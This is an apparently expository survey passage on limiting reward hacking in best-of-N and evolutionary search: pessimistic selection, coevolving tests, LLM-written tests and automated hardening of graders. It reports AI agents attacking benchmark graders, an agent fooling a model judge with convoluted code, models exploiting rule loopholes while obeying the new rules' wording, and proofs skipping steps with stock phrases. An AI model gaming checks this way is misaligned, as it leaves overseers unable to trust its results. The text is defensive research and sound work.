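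*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that a fixed degree of caution can't suit every prompt. In its experiments with up to 1,024 samples, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. The paper's method moves between soft best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism depending on how the top scores for a prompt are spread.

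The program sorts scores between 0 and 1 and computes

κ = (1/K) · Σ ln[(1 − S₍K+1₎)/(1 − S₍i₎)]

over the top K answers, where S₍i₎ is the i-th highest score. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀). An α near 1 gives soft best-of-N, and an α of 2 gives InferenceTimePessimism. If the top ten scores and the eleventh are all about 0.6, κ is close to 0, and selection is aggressive. If one of the ten is 0.999 instead, κ rises to about 0.6. With κ₀ at 0.1, α becomes 1.86, and selection is cautious.

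Hsu and colleagues report better results than with either fixed rule. But κ describes only the scores and not their errors, so the program applies the same caution whether the answer that scores 0.999 is an exploit or an excellent solution. Hsu and colleagues also warn that the estimate is unreliable with fewer than 50 samples.

| Method | What it penalises or limits | What the developer must supply |
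|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | KL divergence from the model's usual answers | A temperature |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Chi-squared divergence from the model's usual answers | β, whose best value depends on the reward model's error and on coverage |
| HedgeTune | Nothing itself; it sets N or the temperature | Answers with both proxy scores and true values |
| Best-of-Tails | A divergence between KL and chi-squared, chosen for each prompt | A temperature, κ₀ and K |
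| Caution | How unusual each answer is | λ, typical answers without labels, and access to the reward model's internal features |

Soft best-of-N needs the least information, but its protection is weak if the temperature is low. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds that it beats best-of-N under some conditions when the search over-optimises the proxy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes two versions of a related approach, regularised best-of-N. One is based on KL divergence, and the other penalises the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart answers are in meaning. According to Yu and colleagues, the computation needed for the Wasserstein version grows with the square of N. With 1,000 samples, there are about 500,000 pairs.

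### Unusual good answers

Pessimism rejects unusual good answers along with exploits. Suppose the 1% of answers that score 1 in the example are the only correct ones. InferenceTimePessimism with β at 0.1 would still return a correct answer only 6% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 almost always would.

Pessimistic scores, which subtract λ times the prediction error from the reward model's score, have the same difficulty. Suppose an exploit scores 4 with a prediction error of 3, an unusual correct proof scores 2.8 with an error of 2, and an ordinary, incomplete proof scores 1.5 with an error of 0.5. The exploit ranks first if λ is below 1, and the incomplete proof ranks first if λ is above 1. No value of λ selects the correct proof. The method can work if the reward model gives the correct proof a high enough score. With a score of 3.4, for example, the correct proof would rank first for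 any λ between 0.6 and about 1.27.

Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on best-of-N, but their theorem assumes that an answer's true value depends only on features that vary among typical answers. Under this assumption, penalising unusual features loses no true value. The assumption may be nearly true for school mathematics in a fixed format, where a strange answer is usually a bad one. It is much less plausible for research problems, where the best answer may use a method the model rarely tries.

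The opposite risk is that a common mistake will receive only a small penalty, because the predictor will have learned from the many answers that contain it. Pessimism therefore suits tasks where good answers are common and exploits are rare. When the model seldom produces a good answer, a true evaluation of the few highest scorers is more useful, because it can separate exploits from discoveries.

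### Pessimism over many generations

The experiments with InferenceTimePessimism, HedgeTune, Best-of-Tails and caution all select once from independent samples. Evolutionary search selects repeatedly, so limiting selection in each round does not limit it over the whole search.

Suppose InferenceTimePessimism selects the parents in every generation, with β at 0.1, and children keep their parents' scores. Exploits again start at 1% of the population and score 1, while everything else scores 0.5. The exploits' share rises to 6% after one generation, 34% after two and 100% after three, because the rule only limits how far each selection departs from the current population, which contains more exploits each time.

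The developer could instead measure the shift from the model's original answers. With β at 0.1 and scores from 0 to 1, no answer could then become more than 11 times as likely as it was at the start. An exploit that the model writes once in a million attempts would stay very rare. But a breakthrough with the same starting probability would also stay very rare, and the main reason to use evolutionary search is to find answers that sampling almost never produces.

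Caution penalizes each answer separately, so the penalty doesn't weaken over generations. But its predictor was trained on first drafts. A proof that has gone through ten revisions may have features that no first draft has, in which case it would receive a large penalty even if it were sound. Retraining the predictor on the current population would reduce that penalty, but if an exploit had already spread, the predictor would learn to treat it as typical. HedgeTune has a similar limitation, since one can't tell from labels for first drafts how the reward model errs on revised answers.

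The rule for combining an ensemble's scores matters more when selection is repeated. Suppose an ensemble has four reward models, and each rewrite has a 10% chance, independently for each model, of adding a feature that makes that model overrate the answer. Later rewrites keep any such features. If the search maximises the mean score, it favours answers that more of the models overrate. In at least 86% of runs, four rounds of 20 rewrites then produce an answer that all four models overrate.

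If the search maximises the lowest score, an answer gains nothing until all four models overrate it. A search that replaces a parent only when the score rises needs all four features to appear in one rewrite, which happens in 0.8% of runs of 80 rewrites. But a real improvement also gains nothing until every model scores it higher, so the search may stop early.

Averaging a judge's grades still helps in repeated selection if the search regrades surviving answers. Suppose the search stores only the first grade for each of 1,000 equally good drafts, and the grades have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The top draft's grade will be about 0.65 too high. A rewrite that is truly better by 0.2 would then beat the stored grade only about once in 80 tries. Regrading the top draft removes most of this overestimate.

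Conservative objective models come closest to a test of pessimism under repeated improvement, because each of the 50 steps starts where the previous one ended. Trabucco and colleagues found the results fairly stable when they changed the number of steps. But they had trained the surrogate against the same procedure they later used to search it. A reward model trained to give low scores to best-of-N outputs could still overrate answers that only many rounds of rewriting would produce.

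## Evolving the tests along with the candidates

Competitive coevolution changes the verifier during the search. It keeps a second population, made up of tests, and selects the tests that the current candidates fail.

### Hillis's sorting networks

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) used this method to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. Human designers had cut the step count from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969, and 60 was still the best known in 1990.

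A network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any other sequence too, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a network sorts 16 numbers correctly. Hillis's first search scored each network on a random sample of tests and let the better half of the population reproduce. The population had 65,536 networks on a grid, where networks bred with near neighbours. All of them started with 32 steps that most of the best known networks share. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 steps.

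Hillis saw two problems. First, the population settled on a few good networks that could improve only by first getting worse. Second, after a few generations nearly every network passed most of the tests, so their scores barely differed. A network that fails on 10 of the 65,536 inputs passes a random sample of 15 tests 99.8% of the time.

The second version added a population of "parasites" on the same grid. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 tests, and its score was the number that the network at its location failed. When a flawed network spread, tests that exposed its flaw spread too and removed its advantage. The best network from this version had 61 steps, one more than the best known. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while these runs were still changing after tens of thousands. Hillis says the results were consistently better and faster, but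 he gives only the size of the best network from each version.

### Disengagement, cycling and over-specialisation

Coevolution can fail in its own ways because each side's score depends on the opponents it happens to meet. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) describes the main failures.

Disengagement occurs when one side wins every contest. If every program fails every test, all the programs score zero and all the tests score full marks, so selection on both sides becomes random. Cartlidge demonstrated this with two populations of 100-bit strings, in which the string with more ones wins each contest. Mutation produced ones and zeros equally often in one population, but produced ones 90% of the time in the other. The favoured population pulled ahead within 50 generations, and the two were never evenly matched again. Without selection, the weaker strings drifted back to about 50 ones.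 In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) point out that this drift is likely to ruin populations that were already close to the best solution.

Cycling happens when a population loses skills that its current opponents don't test. Suppose all the current tests use empty lists. Programs that handle empty lists take over, so tests with repeated numbers start to find more failures and spread. The programs adapt to those, but mutations that break the code for empty lists now persist because no test checks it any more. Tests with empty lists then spread again. Both populations keep changing, but the programs don't get better overall.

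Cartlidge illustrates over-specialisation with tennis. If one population of players has slow reactions, the other can win by hitting the ball harder, and may keep evolving power at the expense of accuracy and stamina. Its players would then lose to an all-round opponent.

The two sides can also settle into a pattern that suits both. In Cartlidge's example, two populations of chess players deliberately lose every game they play as black, so everyone wins half of their games without getting better at chess.

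### Archives, reduced virulence and Pareto coevolution

Archives address cycling. The Hall of Fame, which Christopher Rosin proposed in 1997, stores the best member of every generation, and new candidates face a sample of these as well as current opponents. But the archive keeps growing, so old tests can outnumber current ones. If a program's opponents are drawn at random from 25 current tests and one stored test from each of 500 past generations, only about 5% of them will be current. Cartlidge notes that the search then becomes ordinary evolution against a nearly fixed score and can get stuck in the same way.

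Reduced virulence, developed by Cartlidge and Bullock, addresses disengagement by rewarding tests that some candidates can pass. A test's fitness is

f = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where x is its number of wins divided by the most wins of any test in that generation. The fittest tests are those with x equal to λ, which the designer sets between 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.75, the two populations of strings stayed engaged throughout, even with the 90% bias. Switching to 0.75 after they had disengaged made no difference. By then every test wins every contest, so x is 1 for all of them and the formula gives them all the same fitness.

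Weaker tests also put less selection pressure on the candidates. Cartlidge measured this in a version where strings competed within one population, so neither side could pull ahead.

| λ | Fitness of the test with the most wins | Average number of ones reached, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 94.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 75.1 |

The best setting is therefore the highest λ that still prevents disengagement, but the designer doesn't know that value in advance. A later method adjusts λ automatically during the run. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) reports that this was more efficient than a fixed setting on sorting networks and maze navigation.

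Pareto coevolution addresses over-specialisation by treating each test as a separate objective instead of adding up the results. One program dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The search discards only dominated programs. Suppose program A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, program B passes only test 4, and program C passes tests 1 and 2. A total score would rank B last. Pareto coevolution discards C, because A dominates it, but keeps B, because only B passes test 4.

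The number of survivors can become unmanageable. With 20 pass-or-fail tests, up to 184,756 different patterns of results can coexist without any dominating another. Cartlidge adds that finding the survivors takes a lot of computation and that it isn't obvious which one to use in the end.

### Who supplies the expected answers

Hillis's tests could not be wrong, because the correct output is always the sorted input. For most programs, a language model that writes a test also has to work out the expected output, and it can get it wrong.

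A generated test is also an imperfect verifier. In the coin problem, a model that reasons greedily might write a test whose expected answer for the amount 6 is three coins. The greedy program passes this test, and the correct program fails it because it uses only two coins, 3 + 3.

Selecting tests for the failures they cause makes wrong tests a bigger problem. Every program fails a test that expects 50 coins for the amount 6, so that test gets the highest score for being wrong. Once such tests take over, the populations disengage. Reduced virulence would lower the wrong test's fitness, but it would also lower the fitness of a correct test that no program can pass yet. In Pareto coevolution, one wrong test is enough to keep a correct program from ever dominating a wrong program that passes it, because the correct program fails that test.

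More tests help only under certain conditions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, consider choosing the program that passes the most generated tests. As the number of tests grows, a correct program almost always beats a wrong one if and only if

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

is positive. Here p is the share of tests that are correct, a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b is the chance that it passes a wrong test. The formula assumes that correct programs fail all wrong tests.

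Suppose only 30% of the tests are correct, and a wrong program passes a correct test 40% of the time (a). If it passes a wrong test 10% of the time (b), the correct program's average lead per test (μ) is 0.11, so it will come out ahead given enough tests. If b is 30%, μ is −0.03, and with 1,000 tests the correct program comes out ahead only about 6% of the time. Wrong tests do little harm when their errors are random, because wrong programs fail them too, but they do serious harm when the programs and tests share a misconception, as they may when one model writes both.

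### Generating tests during a search

Some methods avoid predicting expected outputs altogether. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, use a language model to write inputs that separate the current candidates:

1. The model writes several programs and revises each one using the few public tests that come with the problem.
2. It writes some inputs. The system runs every program on them and groups the programs that give the same outputs.
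3. For each pair of groups, the model sees one program from each and writes inputs on which the two should differ.
4. The system runs both programs on these inputs, and the model judges which results are better.
5. The system returns a program from the group with the most wins.

The amount 6 is a good input for comparing the greedy and correct coin programs. The greedy program returns 4 + 1 + 1 and the correct one returns 3 + 3, so we can tell that the second is better by counting coins, without working out the answer beforehand.

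Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing among eight programs on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, using four models from 2024. Their baseline was a random pick from the programs that passed the public tests. Distinguishing inputs raised the share of problems solved by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Generated tests with predicted outputs raised it by 0 to 3.2 points, and having a model compare the programs directly raised it by 0 to 4.3 points. Each result comes from a single run.

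The method can't help if all the programs make the same mistake, because no input will separate them. It also selects only once. A search that wrote new inputs in every generation could start to cycle, so it should keep the old inputs and run them again.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (Ouyang and Chen, 2026) describes a system that selects programs without using the language model or existing tests. It generates inputs by fuzzing, which means altering inputs automatically to exercise as much of the code as possible, and groups programs by how they behave. But with no labels, the groups show only which programs agree, and, as with CRISP, agreement can mislead if most programs share a mistake.

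### Training coders and testers together

Training can make a model's tests more reliable before any search begins. Wang and colleagues had one model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem, and used trusted tests from the data set to identify the correct programs. A generated test earned a positive reward only if every correct program passed it, and the reward grew with the number of wrong programs it caught. If any correct program failed, the test was penalized for each wrong program that passed.

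After training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote correct tests 60% of the time, up from 27%, averaged over five benchmarks. Its programs were correct on the first attempt 35% of the time, up from 30%. Choosing among 16 programs by their results on 16 generated tests added 6 points before training and 11 afterwards.

A simpler reward, which only required correct programs to pass, encouraged tests that were too easy. In an experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong programs passed 42% of the correct tests and 15% of the wrong ones under the simpler reward, compared with 37% and 9% under the full one. Even at the higher rates, μ is positive as long as more than about 20% of the tests are correct. But these rates are averages, and b could be much higher on a problem the model consistently misunderstands.

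In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model in two stages to write tests, using a known correct solution to check each test. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if the correct solution passes it. In the second, a wrong program that the model has written recently must also fail the test. Starting with the second stage fails for weak models because they almost never earn the reward, which is another example of disengagement.

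The table shows the percentage of problems solved without public tests on TACO, a set of programming problems. The methods in the last two rows choose among 16 programs.

| Method | 1.5B model, before → after | 7B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6 → 12.3 | 14.4 → 24.1 |
| Choice by a reward model | 12.7 → 15.7 | 24.9 → 31.1 |
| Choice by the model's own tests | 5.8 → 20.5 | 18.7 → 35.4 |

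Before training, the smaller model's tests were almost useless, and a separate reward model chose better candidates for both model sizes. After training, the tests chose better candidates than the reward model did.

Xu and colleagues also prove that selection becomes reliable with enough tests if the tests expose each wrong program more often than they contain a wrong answer. This experiment used 16 programs and one test for each. At that size, the bound guarantees nothing unless the first rate exceeds the second by more than 0.58, so the measured gains are better evidence than the theorem.

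Both methods need trusted tests or solutions during training, but the trained tester can then work without them. Wang and colleagues used a trained 4-billion-parameter tester to choose among programs written by GPT-4o-mini, and accuracy was 5.5 points higher on average than when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own tests.

### Patching loopholes as attackers find them

AlphaEvolve's users closed loopholes in their evaluation functions by hand. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates this work for tasks in which an AI agent acts on a computer and a program grades the result. One model attacks the grader, a second patches it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The third is needed because a grader that rejected everything would stop every attack but also reject honest solutions.

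On KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics processors, patching cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a fix found on one task protects the others. To save computation on KernelBench, the researchers checked patches against a single reference solution, and one patch blocked a legitimate programming method that this solution didn't use.

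Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first move the grader to a separate sandbox that the agent can't change. Each patch to the grader then has to pass a review. The patched grader must also accept a stored collection of honest solutions, which works like a Hall of Fame, and let a fresh solver succeed. The table shows results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The weaker GPT-5.6-Luna made the repairs, and Claude Opus 5 then made the honest attempts and the attacks.

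| Grader | Honest attempts accepted | Attacks that succeed without seeing the grader's code | Attacks that succeed after reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Sandbox and one round of repair, patches checked | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Sandbox and one round of repair, patches unchecked | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
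| Sandbox and repeated attack and repair, patches checked | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated rounds of attack and repair blocked more attacks than a single repair based on up to 15 collected attacks, because each patch changes which weaknesses are left to find. Without the checks, a single repair made the grader stricter with all solvers, including honest ones. Even the best grader failed against most attacks by an agent that had read its code. An evolutionary search doesn't normally have access to that code, but thousands of scored attempts can reveal a good deal about it.

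The models' weights stay fixed throughout this process, and either a search or a training run can use the repaired grader. Training can also reveal loopholes by itself. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fool a model judge by filling its answers with complicated code. The researchers stopped this by adding a check on style.

Patching works less well when the rules are written in ordinary language. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulations of rule systems, such as airline ticket conditions, and rewarded models for good outcomes under the rules. Each time a model exploited a loophole, a written rule was added against it. In five of the simulations, training continued for 100 rounds. The highest scores came early, but the models kept finding loopholes to the end. Many of the later strategies followed the wording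 of the new rules while using the old mechanism.

In the same study, evolutionary search had no consistent advantage over independent sampling at finding exploits. On 32 simulations based on real regulations, best-of-N rediscovered 54% of the known loopholes and evolutionary search 53%, with the same number of attempts. On two sets of invented rules, evolution was 8 points ahead on one and 1 point behind on the other. These loopholes may take fewer steps to find than the exploits of a reward model, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

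A developer who adds a description of each exploit to a judge's prompt can expect the same difficulty. Some of MiniMax's proofs used the phrase "it can be shown" to skip the hardest step. If the prompt forbids that phrase, the search can still produce proofs that use "one easily checks" instead. Requiring the judge to find the justification for every step addresses the skipping itself, though the judge can still accept a wrong justification.
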